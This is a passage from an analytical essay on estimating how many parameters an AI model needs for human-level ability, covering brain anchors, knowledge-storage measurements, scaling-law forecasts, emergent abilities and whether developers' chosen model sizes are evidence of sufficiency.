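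This correction affects size as well as dates. Cotra's 300 trillion parameters assume the methods of 2020. If efficiency gains reduce parameters and data by the same factor, the size needed falls by the square root of the total gain. Over six years, a gain of 30% a year would reduce the size to about 140 trillion parameters, a threefold gain each year to 11 trillion, and a tenfold gain each year to 300 billion. All three rates appear in serious estimates, so Yudkowsky's point about knowledge is a strong one even for someone who accepts Cotra's starting figure.

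None of this tests the starting figure of 300 trillion parameters. Nobody has reported training a model that large, and a forecast can get the date right from the wrong model size if other errors offset the mistake.

### What a brain proves

We know from the human brain that some arrangement of 100 trillion or more synapses can do what people do. That arrangement develops from a human genome, learns by the brain's own method and has a human life to learn from, and each of these conditions matters.

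The brain's size doesn't prove that a model must be that large. Brains had to be made of living cells, kept fed and able to control a body, and a design that worked well enough to evolve isn't necessarily the smallest possible. Much smaller networks are already enough for particular abilities. The largest Llama 3 model is very good at school mathematics with less than 1/700 of Cotra's 300 trillion parameters.

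The brain also doesn't prove that its scale is sufficient for today's methods. Someone who hears speech for 16 hours a day for 30 years, at 2.5 words per second, hears about 1.6 billion words. That is roughly one word for every 60,000 synapses, while the Chinchilla rule is 20 tokens per parameter. People also learn by seeing and doing, but the brain clearly doesn't learn language the way current models do.

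Under the Chinchilla rule, a dense model with 300 trillion parameters would need 6 quadrillion training tokens, 30 times the 200 trillion unique tokens that Nesov assumes are available. Training it would take about 10³¹ FLOP, nearly 10,000 times the budget in the earlier OpenAI example. If trained on less data, the model could perform poorly despite having as many parameters as the brain has synapses. Size isn't sufficient even among brains, since an elephant's brain weighs about three times as much as a human's.

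### Bits per parameter

In 2024, Allen-Zhu and Li directly measured how much knowledge language models can store. They trained models on invented biographies, so that they knew exactly how much information the text contained. They found that a model can store about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter if each fact appears about 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit if each fact appears 100 times.

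Morris and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-style models on random sequences, which have no patterns to learn, so a model can predict them only by memorising them. The models held about 3.6 bits per parameter. The two results are compatible, because recalling a fact when asked is harder than reproducing a sequence.

Suppose that a developer wants a model to know three things about each of a billion people:

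1. A birth date within one century is one of 36,525 days, which takes log₂(36,525), or 15.2 bits.
2. A birthplace chosen from 100,000 towns takes 16.6 bits.
3. An occupation chosen from 1,000 takes 10.0 bits.
4. Each person therefore takes about 42 bits, and a billion people take 42 billion bits.
5. At 2 bits per parameter, the model needs about 21 billion parameters. At 1 bit, it needs 42 billion.

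This estimate gives a sufficient size for a stated ability, using a stated method. It also depends on the training data. If each record is 40 tokens long and the model must be trained on it 1,000 times, the developer needs 40 trillion tokens, more than twice as many as Meta used for Llama 3. Few facts about ordinary people appear 1,000 times on the internet, so natural text would require even more tokens.

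Storage limits also explain why a large model can't memorise all its training text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the largest Llama 3 model could hold about 1.5 trillion bits, but its training text contains around 43 trillion bits that the model can't predict, if the refitted Chinchilla formula roughly applies. Morris and colleagues found that models memorise until they reach capacity, then begin to rely more on general patterns.

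This method is of very little use for estimating how many parameters reasoning needs. A table of the sums of all pairs of numbers below a million would have a trillion entries of about 21 bits each. Storing it at 2 bits per parameter would take about 10 trillion parameters, but the rule for carrying digits fits on a page. *The Scaling Hypothesis*, a 2020 essay by the independent writer Gwern Branwen, suggests that training pushes a network from memorising the table towards learning the rule. Memorising is easier at first, but with enough varied examples it takes up more space than the general procedure. Nobody has measured how many parameters such a procedure needs for arithmetic, let alone for scientific research.

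The larger DeepSeek-V4 model was likewise far ahead of the smaller one on factual recall but only slightly ahead on several reasoning tests. A developer could use bits per parameter to set a minimum size for a model that has to answer factual questions without looking anything up. A model with a search tool could have fewer parameters.

The storage figures can also be used to estimate the number of parameters without assuming one per synapse. Moravec's 100 trillion bytes are 800 trillion bits, which would take 400 trillion parameters at 2 bits each. This is close to Cotra's central figure, but the agreement means little because Moravec assumed that each synapse stores one byte.

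### A theorem about smooth fits

In *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (2021), Bubeck and Sellke proved that a network needs at least about n × d parameters to fit n examples smoothly, where d is the number of values needed to describe each input. Roughly n parameters can be enough to memorise the examples, but the network's output may then jump when the input changes slightly.

Smoothness here means a limit on how fast the output can change as the input changes. If a model has p parameters, its steepest slope has to be at least about

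√(n × d/p)

ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, has about 1.28 million training images. At the usual resolution, each image has 150,528 values, so n × d is about 190 billion. A network with 100 million parameters that memorised all the labels would need slopes about 44 times as steep as one with 190 billion parameters. The true requirement is probably lower, because neighbouring pixels resemble each other and the images vary in far fewer than 150,528 independent ways.

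The theorem applies only if the labels contain some random noise and the model fits them so closely that it must have memorised some of that noise. The inputs also have to be spread out in a particular way, and the proof uses squared error, not the loss that language models use.

Language models don't usually memorise noise in this sense. In the loss formula, E is the unpredictable part of text, and the loss of a model trained on each token about once stays above E, so the theorem sets no minimum size for that model. Applying the theorem anyway, with Llama 3's 15.6 trillion tokens as n and the 16,384 numbers it uses to represent each token as d, would give a minimum of about 2.6 × 10¹⁷ parameters. The largest Llama 3 model works well even though that minimum is more than 600,000 times its size.

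The result helps explain why networks with far more parameters than training examples can be useful, and why image classifiers may need to be large to resist small malicious changes to a picture. It concerns how well a model fits its training data, so a model that satisfies the bound may still lack the ability its developer wants.

### Assuming a human-level loss

A scaling law gives the model size needed to reach any loss above E. To use it to find the size needed for human-level ability, someone has to decide which loss corresponds to that ability.

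*The Scaling Hypothesis* puts human performance at about 0.7 bits per character, based on how well people guess the next letter of a text. It argues that a model with a lower loss would have to understand causes, logic and other people's intentions, because it could not otherwise predict text that depends on them. It also gives reasons for doubt, including that there might not be enough text to teach these things, or that a model might keep memorising details without learning to reason.

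The refitted Chinchilla formula can convert the human figure of 0.7 bits per character into a model size. At Llama 3's 3.94 characters per token, that figure is 2.76 bits per token, or 1.91 in the formula's natural-logarithm units. This loss is 0.095 above E, and the formula predicts that a compute-optimal model reaches it with about 300 billion parameters. The estimate is rough because the formula's constants and the characters-per-token figure come from different developers' models.

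The answer depends heavily on the human figure. The essay quotes a range of 0.6 to 1.3 bits from the mathematician Claude Shannon's 1951 experiments. At 1.3 bits, the formula gives about 80 million parameters, fewer than GPT-1 had. At 0.6 bits, the loss is below E, so no model would be large enough.

The standard is also doubtful. Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that people are worse than even small language models at guessing the next token. A model can gain an advantage through spelling, common phrases and memorised facts, and still fail at reasoning. The passages that need the most thought are rare, so they have little effect on average loss. In the essay's example, a model that always chooses correctly between "he" and "she" gains less than 0.02 bits per character over one that guesses.

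In 2023, Barnett and Besiroglu of Epoch AI tried to avoid this problem with what they called the direct approach. They asked how much text a model could write before a judge could tell that no human wrote it, rather than how well people predict text. If a model can write a whole research paper that no judge can distinguish from a human's, it can presumably do the thinking that goes into one.

Suppose an ideal judge knows exactly how likely each token is under both the human and the model. The loss above E is the average amount of evidence the judge gains per token about which of them wrote the text. Reaching odds of 100 to 1 takes ln(100), or about 4.6 units of evidence. At Llama 3's budget, the predicted loss is 0.075 above E, so the judge needs about 61 tokens, or a couple of sentences.

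Human judges are less perceptive, so the method adds a factor for how much more text they need. The table applies the method to a text of 10,000 tokens, roughly a research paper, with the refitted Chinchilla constants and 20 tokens per parameter. The three factors are illustrative.

| Text a human judge needs, relative to an ideal judge | Loss above E | Training compute, in FLOP | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
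| The same amount | 0.0005 | 10³⁸ | 900 quadrillion |
| 10 times as much | 0.005 | 2 × 10³² | 1.4 quadrillion |
| 50 times as much | 0.023 | 3 × 10²⁸ | 15 trillion |

The answer changes nearly 60,000-fold depending on a factor that nobody has measured well. The method also needs an accurate value for E, and that value depends heavily on the choice of loss formula. Barnett and Besiroglu treat the result as an upper bound because a model, such as a reasoning model that checks its work, may do a job well without imitating human writing perfectly. But the bound holds only if the scaling law remains accurate at losses far below any that researchers have measured.

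### From test scores to 100 trillion

The computer scientist Boaz Barak (2022), in *Injecting some numbers into the AGI debate*, also extrapolated, but from test scores and practical needs instead of loss. He assumed for the sake of argument that scale alone would produce a system that could work as an above-average employee in many remote jobs, and estimated that it would need 10 to 100 trillion parameters.

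Barak based part of his case on BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks on which many models of the time scored below 20 out of 100. Scores rose roughly with the logarithm of model size. Barak thought a model would need at least ten times as many parameters as Google's PaLM, which had half a trillion, to fully solve the collection. He also cited a rough estimate by Jascha Sohl-Dickstein that 1 to 10 trillion parameters would be enough for expert performance on 80% of the tasks.

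Barak expected real work to need more, for two reasons. First, errors accumulate over a long task. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes 20 steps without a mistake only 36% of the time. At 99%, it succeeds 82% of the time, but he expected the last few points of reliability to be hard to gain. Second, an employee has to remember last week's work, and GPT-3 could take in only about three pages of text.

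Better methods have since solved much of the second problem. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and can take in a million tokens, nearly 500 times as many as GPT-3. This weakens the case that a model must be as large as Barak estimated, because the length of the text was one of his reasons for a larger model.

Barak then estimated the cost of such a model. Under the Chinchilla rule, ten times the parameters take a hundred times the compute. Starting from $5 million for GPT-3, he estimated that training would cost $50 billion for 10 trillion parameters and $5 trillion for 100 trillion, at 2022 prices. Running the smaller model in place of one worker would cost $100 to $1,000 an hour. He concluded that useful general AI was probably achievable but would take more than scale.

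### Nine orders of magnitude

The estimates have different targets, so they shouldn't all agree. The table includes the worked examples above.

| Method | What the size is meant to achieve | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Genome anchor (Cotra) | Transformative AI | about 8 × 10⁸ |
| Storage at 2 bits per parameter | Three facts about each of a billion people | 2 × 10¹⁰ |
| Smoothness theorem | Memorising ImageNet smoothly | up to 2 × 10¹¹ |
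| Loss of 0.7 bits per character | Predicting text as well as a person | 3 × 10¹¹ |
| BIG-bench trend (Sohl-Dickstein) | Expert scores on 80% of the tasks | 10¹² to 10¹³ |
| Test scores and practical needs (Barak) | Doing many remote jobs | 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ |
| One parameter per synapse | Matching the brain | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ |
| Neural network anchors (Cotra) | Transformative AI | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |
| Direct approach | Imitating a research paper | 1.5 × 10¹³ to 9 × 10¹⁷ |

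The estimates span about nine orders of magnitude, from the genome anchor to the strictest version of the direct approach. Without the genome anchor, the estimates for broad human-level ability still run from 10 trillion to 900 quadrillion parameters. The low end is close to Li's estimate of GPT-5.5's size. The high end is 90,000 times larger, so under the Chinchilla rule, training a model of that size would take about 8 billion times as much compute.

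In the accounts in the previous section, no developer mentions using such an estimate to set a model's size. Closed developers may have made such calculations privately.

At least one of their leaders, Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's CEO, knows the idea well. He prompted Carlsmith's investigation and advised on Cotra's, though both authors say their conclusions are their own. Cotra used her parameter count to estimate when somebody could afford the training run, and she described her ratio of computation to parameters as only "a rough empirical relationship".

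## Can a developer tell in advance whether an affordable size will be enough?

Before committing its budget to one large run, a developer can try to predict the loss the run will reach and the tasks the finished model will be able to do. Developers have predicted the loss more successfully than the tasks.

### Predicting the loss

The best-known forecast is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Shortly after the GPT-4 run began, and without using any of its results, the company fitted a formula to much smaller models that it had trained in the same way:

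L(C) = a × C^b + c

Here b is negative, and c is the loss that would remain however much compute the developer used. Each of the small models had used at most about a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI measured the loss on internal code that it had kept out of the training data. It reports that the formula predicted GPT-4's final loss "with high accuracy" and shows this on a chart, but doesn't give the size of the error.

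A broader study suggests that such accuracy is unusual. In *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2024) collected results for 485 models from more than 40 families, whose members differ only in size and amount of training. They fitted more than 1,000 scaling laws without using each family's largest models, then compared the predictions with those models' actual loss. At best, the predictions were typically off by about 4%. Part of this error is chance, because two runs of the same design that start from different random numbers can differ by up to 3.5%. Assuming that the largest model would do no better than the smaller ones gave an average error of 18%.

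An error of 4% is small enough for comparing many designs, but it is large for predicting the result of a frontier-budget run. By the refitted Chinchilla formula, a run with Llama 3's budget reaches a loss of about 1.89, which is 0.075 above the minimum E. If the loss came in 4% higher than forecast, or 0.076, the run would do no better than a well-planned run on a fiftieth of the budget. A 1% miss would be equivalent to losing more than two thirds of the budget.

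Prediction errors vary widely between model families. Choshen and colleagues also tried using part of another family's scaling law. For OLMo, an open model, they predicted the loss of the 7-billion-parameter version from 1-billion-parameter runs with an error below 1%. For Meta's OPT, their predictions for the 175-billion-parameter version were off by 37% when they started from an 8.7-billion-parameter model and by 15% when they started from a 30-billion-parameter one.

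Poor tuning may explain some of the bad forecasts. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) studied hyperparameters, the settings a developer chooses before training, such as the learning rate. They fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested the laws on a model with 268 million. When they tried 4 combinations of settings at each size, they could see no law. With 64 the law was visible but predicted poorly, and it became accurate only with 256. Small models are harder to tune. About 8% of the combinations came close to the best result at 4 million parameters, compared with 28% at 134 million. A developer who tunes its small models carelessly can therefore get a misleading curve, though Lourie and colleagues warn that small errors still compound when a developer extends even a well-tuned law far beyond the models used to fit it.

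A developer can also check a forecast partway through the run. MIT EECS's *How to build AI scaling laws for efficient LLM training*, an account of the Choshen study, recommends training the target model on about 30% of its data and extrapolating from there. This can save the rest of the budget if the run is going badly, but by then the developer has already chosen the size.

### From loss to a test score

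Research that Lourie and colleagues review suggests that models trained on the same data have the same abilities once they reach the same loss, even if they differ in size or design. But a developer still doesn't know which abilities go with a loss that no model has reached yet, so knowing that loss in advance isn't enough.

Meta tried to bridge the gap for Llama 3 with a forecast in two steps, using the same small models that it had used to choose the size. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes it for the ARC Challenge, a set of multiple-choice school science questions:

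1. Meta measured how much probability each small model gave to the correct answers, and fitted a straight line relating the logarithm of that probability to training compute. The line predicts the figure for the full budget.
2. It fitted an S-shaped curve relating that figure to accuracy, the share of questions a model gets right. Reading the predicted figure off this curve gives a predicted score.

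The forecast covered a 3,800-fold increase in compute and was only slightly below the largest model's actual score. The second step also needed results from the older Llama 2 models, which had used more compute than Meta's small experiments. The method therefore works best when a developer already has models that do fairly well on the test.

OpenAI tested its own methods more strictly by recording its predictions before GPT-4 had finished training. It used models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute to predict how often GPT-4 would solve problems from HumanEval, a collection of programming problems. It set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty and made a prediction for each group. The predictions were accurate or nearly so for most groups, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest one. The method requires every small model to solve a problem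 at least once in many attempts, because the formula cannot use a success rate of zero. The method therefore leaves out the problems on which a larger model might show a new ability.

OpenAI also reports a trend that reversed. Larger models had been doing worse on Hindsight Neglect, which tests whether a model can judge a bet by its odds rather than its outcome, but GPT-4 did much better. A developer who extended the earlier trend would have predicted that GPT-4 would do poorly.

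OpenAI said it planned to register predictions for more abilities before its later large runs. In 2025, Mark Chen said that GPT-4.5 had performed as the company expected, but this is weaker evidence because he said it after the results were known.

### Do abilities appear suddenly?

Forecasts from small models fail if an ability is absent at small sizes and then appears at a large one. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of such cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* and called these abilities emergent. Typically, models score no better than guessing over a wide range of sizes, and then the score rises sharply. The table shows where some of these abilities first appeared. LaMDA is an early Google language model.

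| Ability | Model | Parameters | Training compute, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| The same arithmetic test | LaMDA | 68 billion | 10²³ |
| Beating chance on MMLU | Chinchilla | 70 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Beating chance on MMLU | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Beating chance on MMLU | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
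| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

The size at which an ability appears differs between model families. LaMDA needed five times as many parameters as GPT-3 for the same arithmetic, and Gopher needed four times as many as Chinchilla to beat chance on MMLU. Wei and colleagues stress that these thresholds are not fixed and that better data could lower them. The thresholds are also rough estimates, because each is the size of the smallest model that succeeded among the few sizes tested.

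The last row shows how easily developers can misjudge why a model fails. When GPT-3 did no better than chance on a test of word meanings, its developers suspected the model's design or training objective and proposed a different kind of model. PaLM later succeeded with a design similar to GPT-3's and about eight times as much compute.

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that the way researchers score answers creates the jumps. If a model gets each digit of a sum right with probability p, independently of the other digits, it gets all L digits right with probability p^L.

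| Probability of each digit being right | Whole answer right, 5 digits | Whole answer right, 10 digits |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 17% | 3% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% |

The first column rises steadily, while the last stays near zero and then rises sharply. A short test exaggerates the effect, because a model that is right once in 1,000 attempts will usually score zero on 100 questions and seem to lack the ability altogether.

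Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on GPT-3 models doing multiplication and addition. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, the same outputs improved smoothly with model size. Testing on many more questions showed that even the small models did better than chance. In BIG-bench, two ways of scoring accounted for more than 92% of the reported jumps. One gives credit only for an exactly correct string of text, and the other only when the model rates the correct option highest. For LaMDA, the jumps disappeared when they used the Brier score, which measures how far a model's probabilities are from the truth.

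This result helps a developer who can measure gradual improvement in small models. But users usually need the whole answer to be right, and the build-up of mistakes that worried Barak also magnifies forecasting errors. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete 100 steps without a mistake 37% of the time, but at 98% per step this falls to 13%. A forecast that is off by one percentage point per step is therefore off by a factor of nearly three for the whole task.

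Other researchers found jumps that remain when the scoring changes. Wei and colleagues had already thought the scoring explanation incomplete, because jumps also occur on tasks where a model only picks a category. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested the explanation on MMLU and on C-Eval, a Chinese exam collection. Performance began to improve only after the pre-training loss fell below a certain level, whether the researchers measured it by accuracy, the probability of the correct answer or the Brier score. A November 2026 survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, concludes that scoring explains only some of the reported jumps, since researchers have seen sharp changes in continuous measures and inside models during single training runs.

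Chance can also produce a jump. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes small models trained to add numbers longer than those in their training data. At many sizes, runs that differed only in their random starting point fell into two groups, one that did well and one that did badly. Anyone who trained only one model at each size could therefore see a smooth trend or a sudden breakthrough, depending on luck. The effect may be weaker in frontier models, since these were small networks on an artificial task, but a developer that can afford only one large run can't repeat it to see how much the result depended on chance.

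### How often scores follow a trend

Researchers disagree about on how many tests a developer can forecast a model's score. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined published results for 46 tasks and found only 18 (39%) on which scores improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell. On the others, scores got worse, rose and fell, jumped, varied too much to show a pattern, or showed no trend.

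Small changes in the experiment also mattered. Lourie and colleagues could compare two independent sets of models on ten tasks, and the trends clearly differed on three. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, one set's performance followed a clean curve while the other's rose and fell. The teams that tested them had used different numbers of answer choices. A scaling law for a test may therefore hold only for one team's version of it.

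Apple researchers reached a more hopeful conclusion. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, trained 130 models of up to 17 billion parameters and tested them on 12 benchmarks. They skipped the loss and predicted accuracy, Q, directly from compute:

−ln Q = A/C^α

They fitted A and α separately for each benchmark and adjusted multiple-choice scores so that random guessing scores zero. They then used runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP to predict the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The error averaged 2.0 percentage points and ranged from 0.5 on SciQ, a set of science questions, to 5.6 on GSM8K. They also found that the direct formula predicted better than a two-step method like Meta's, because errors in the first step carry over into the second.

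Differences in method explain much of the disagreement between the two studies. Krajewski and colleagues kept the data, the design and the ratio of tokens to parameters fixed, chose well-known benchmarks and extrapolated over a short distance. They also left out results within five points of chance when fitting the curves. Lourie and colleagues included many more tasks, some of which small models can barely do. A developer that controls its own experiments is in a position closer to Apple's, but it has to extrapolate much further than 6.7 times.

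Multiple-choice scores are harder to predict because they also depend on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong answers. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) tracked individual questions from the ARC Challenge. The probability of the correct answer rose closely with compute for about 90% of the questions, but only about 40% showed so close a link when the researchers compared that probability with those of the wrong options. If the right answer goes from 2% to 4% while a wrong one goes from 1% to 5%, the model has become better at predicting the text but now gets the question wrong. Meta's forecast for the same test could still succeed because it was for the average over all the questions, where such shifts partly cancel out.

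More flexible methods reduce the error but still need data from the test itself. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a small neural network to predict a model's later scores from its earlier ones. The network's average error over 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard S-shaped curve. Because it needs the model's earlier scores, it is more useful for monitoring a run than for choosing a size beforehand.

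### What training after the forecast changes

All these methods predict how well a model will perform at the end of pre-training. In 2023 this was often close enough to how the finished model performed. OpenAI found that GPT-4 did equally well on multiple-choice exam questions before and after post-training, so a forecast for one version would have worked for the other.

Later post-training has widened the gap between forecasts and the finished model's performance. If SemiAnalysis is right that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model as GPT-4o, a forecast based only on the base model's size and pre-training would have predicted the same score for all of them. Meta added tool use to Llama 3 in post-training and also saw strong improvements in coding and reasoning at that stage.

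Reinforcement learning has scaling laws of its own. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) finds that the share of problems a model solves follows an S-shaped curve. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) writes it as

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

C is now the compute spent on reinforcement learning, R₀ is the score at the start, and A is the score at which improvement levels off. C_mid is the compute needed to reach half of the total gain, and B sets how steeply the score rises. None of these constants can be calculated from the number of parameters. A developer has to begin reinforcement learning to estimate them, and the 2025 study leaves out roughly the first 1,500 chip-hours because early results are unstable. The developer could begin with a smaller model, but would then have to guess how the constants change with size.

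The ceiling, A, is the hardest part to estimate. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* reports that most runs stop long before the curve levels off, so a straight line on a logarithmic scale fits the results about as well as an S-shaped curve. Both gave reliable predictions for up to twice the compute in mathematics, but were less reliable in coding and planning. With much more compute, their predictions must diverge, because the straight line keeps rising while the S-shaped curve levels off. The 2025 study also measured progress on held-out problems of the same kind as those in training, so it provides little evidence of how far the gains carry over to other work.

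Longer reasoning and repeated attempts also change the score without changing the model's size. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time and its attempts are independent, it has a 64% chance of solving the problem at least once in 20 attempts. Krajewski and colleagues extended their formula to cover repeated attempts at programming problems, and found that extra attempts helped more for models trained with more compute. A forecast therefore has to specify both the training budget and the number of attempts allowed. Tools can matter even more, since a model that passes a long sum to a calculator doesn't need to be large enough to do the sum itself.

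New techniques can also lower a threshold soon after researchers report it. Wei and colleagues cite a study in which training on written instructions worsened the performance of models with 8 billion parameters or fewer and helped only at around 68 billion. Shortly afterwards, another team got the same benefit in smaller models with a different design.

### Working back from a score to a size

A developer with a reliable curve for a test can run the calculation in reverse, as an engineer does, starting from the score it needs. Solving Apple's formula for compute gives

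C = (A/(−ln Q))^(1/α)

and at 20 tokens per parameter the model size grows as the square root of C. The table uses an illustrative α of 0.3 and starts from a model that scores 80%.

| Required accuracy | Compute, relative to the 80% model | Parameters, relative to the 80% model |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 12 | 3.5 |
| 95% | 130 | 12 |
| 99% | 31,000 | 175 |

This size is sufficient as defined in the first section, but the estimate is imprecise. If the forecast for the 90% model may be two points too high or too low, as in Apple's experiments, the compute needed could lie anywhere in a fourfold range and the model size in a twofold range. Going from 80% to 90% also requires more than the 6.7-fold increase over which Krajewski and colleagues tested the formula. The last row is the least reliable because many tests contain wrong or ambiguous answers that make 99% unattainable at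 any size.

The estimate applies to one test and one way of building the model. The developer has to fit the curve again if it changes the training text, adds reinforcement learning or gives the model a search tool. The direct approach is meant to avoid depending on any particular test, but it needs figures for human judgement that nobody has measured well.

When no existing model can do a task at all, such as running a long research project unaided, a developer has no scores above zero to fit a curve to. It can then forecast performance only if it finds a part of the task on which smaller models already improve with size, and if success on that part leads to success on the whole task.

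## Does the size a developer chose show that the size is enough?

A developer has to choose a model's size even when it can't forecast what the model will be able to do. Suppose a leading company spends billions of dollars on a model with 10 trillion parameters. The way developers choose sizes gives us little reason to think the company judged 10 trillion to be enough, even though its staff know far more than the public.

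### The argument in steps

1. The sizing rule of Hoffmann and colleagues turns a training budget into a number of parameters, without reference to any target ability.
2. The budget depends on the developer's chips, time and money.
3. A developer with that budget would therefore have chosen the same size whether or not the size was enough for a particular ability.
4. If an event is equally likely whether a claim is true or false, learning of the event gives no reason to become more or less confident in the claim.
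5. The developer's choice is therefore no evidence that the size is enough.

This form of the argument is a reconstruction from what developers and researchers have published about sizing. The fourth step is a standard rule of probability. Gwern Branwen applies it to a related question in *The Scaling Hypothesis* when he dismisses AI researchers' comments about risk because they would say the same things whether or not scale leads to intelligence. The third step is the most open to challenge.

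### The argument in probabilities

Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability on new evidence, is simplest when written with odds:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio here is the probability that the developer would choose this size if it were enough, divided by the probability that the developer would choose it if it were not. Someone who gives the size a 20% chance of being enough has odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. If the argument is right, the ratio is 1, so learning of the developer's choice leaves the odds at 0.25 and the probability at 20%.

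The number of parameters can still matter. Suppose someone thinks that broad human-level ability needs between 10 trillion and 900 quadrillion parameters, the range of estimates in the section on theory, and gives each factor of ten in that range the same probability. A model with 100 trillion parameters then has a 20% chance of being large enough, and one with 300 trillion has a 30% chance. The increase comes only from the larger size, so learning that the developer chose 300 trillion to suit its chips would not change the 30% figure.

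Tests of the finished model are evidence of whether it is large enough. Suppose a large enough model would pass a realistic trial nine times in ten, and one that is too small would pass one time in ten. If the model had a 20% chance of being large enough before the trial, passing would multiply the odds by 9 and raise that chance to about 69%, while failing would divide the odds by 9 and lower it to about 3%.

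| Likelihood ratio | Starting from 5% | Starting from 20% | Starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 20% | 50% |
| 1.5 | 7% | 27% | 60% |
| 3 | 14% | 43% | 75% |
| 9 | 32% | 69% | 90% |

A model that fails a test might have passed at the same size with a different training method. If SemiAnalysis is right that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on GPT-4o's base model, a size that was too small for some tasks in 2024 was enough for them a year later.

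### Companies choose their budgets too

The third step treats the budget as given, but a company that expects a large model to be extremely valuable has a reason to raise more money and buy more chips. Suppose a well-informed company would have a 60% chance of committing to a very large budget if the resulting size would be enough, and a 40% chance if it would not. The likelihood ratio is then 1.5, so seeing the company commit would raise a 20% chance that the size is enough to 27%.

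Outsiders can't easily tell how closely budgets follow such expectations. The most detailed account comes from Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *We are near the end of the exponential*. Amodei put the chance of what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center" at about 90% within ten years, and his hunch was that it would arrive much sooner. Yet he described buying compute mainly according to expected revenue.

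Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year and was running at roughly $10 billion a year at the start of 2026. Data centres take a year or two to build, so the company has to order compute well ahead. If revenue kept growing tenfold a year, it would reach $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027, and Anthropic could order compute to match. But Amodei said that if it did so and revenue came to only $800 billion, nothing could save the company from bankruptcy. He therefore planned for hundreds of billions of dollars rather than trillions.

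Patel objected that someone with Amodei's expectations should want $10 trillion of compute by 2029. Amodei answered that the industry was on course to spend several trillion dollars a year by 2028 or 2029. His expectations probably raise Anthropic's budget, so the likelihood ratio is above 1. But the size of that budget depends on how much customers will pay and how soon, and revenue can grow quickly with models that are far less capable than a country of geniuses.

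A company can also spend heavily because it expects a better product, without expecting the product to be sufficient for any particular goal. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a smaller company, SSI, made this point to Patel in November 2025, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. He said companies love scaling up pre-training because it is "a very low-risk way of investing your resources". They know they will get something for the money, he said, whereas research might produce nothing.

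Budgets also reflect old expectations. According to *AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all* (Lockwood, 2026), the site for Microsoft's Fairwater data centre in Wisconsin was sold in mid-2023, and the machine was due for completion in 2026. The budget for a model trained there therefore depends partly on what people believed just after GPT-4 came out.

Several companies making the same bet provide little more evidence than one when they act on a shared belief. If four companies each provided an independent likelihood ratio of 1.5, the ratios would multiply to about 5 and raise a probability of 20% to 56%. But the companies have read the same research and watch one another closely, so their choices aren't independent. The belief they share is also much older than the present spending. *Hype, Sustainability, and the Price of the Bigger-is-Better Paradigm in AI*, a 2024 paper, traces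 it to the developers of AlexNet, who wrote in 2012 that their results would improve "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets".

Investment does affect the chance of success, because it pays for larger models. *If an AI financial bubble popped, how much would that change*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, distinguishes between finance as an input to advanced AI and finance as an indicator of it. Chips bought out of misplaced optimism can still train a model that turns out to be large enough, but the optimism is weak evidence that the model will be.

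A company may also be confident in its chosen size because of private results from smaller models. Its choice would then be indirect evidence of those results, and outsiders could reasonably use a ratio above 1.5. But the published record of forecasting suggests that such results predict loss much better than they predict new abilities.

### Why build a smaller model than the budget allows?

The argument assumes that developers build the largest model that makes good use of their budget. Some build smaller ones, which could mean they judged the smaller size to be enough.

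Developers usually have other reasons for choosing a model's size, such as the cost of serving users. Transformer reports that a training run far larger than those of the time would have tied up about half of OpenAI's chips for three months. Most companies would also have had to spread such a run over several data centres, which is less efficient.

Amodei gave Patel a simplified example of when a company stops enlarging its model. Suppose a company spends $100 billion a year on compute and uses half of it for training. Raising the training share to 70% would cost another $20 billion and give it 1.4 times the training compute. Amodei thinks the company might do better to spend that money on serving customers or hiring engineers, because ability grows roughly with the logarithm of compute. The model would be only 18% larger with 1.4 times the compute, by the square-root rule.

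A company that decides a larger model isn't worth the extra cost may still want abilities its model lacks. If chip prices fell by half, the company would probably train a larger model, even though its goals hadn't changed.

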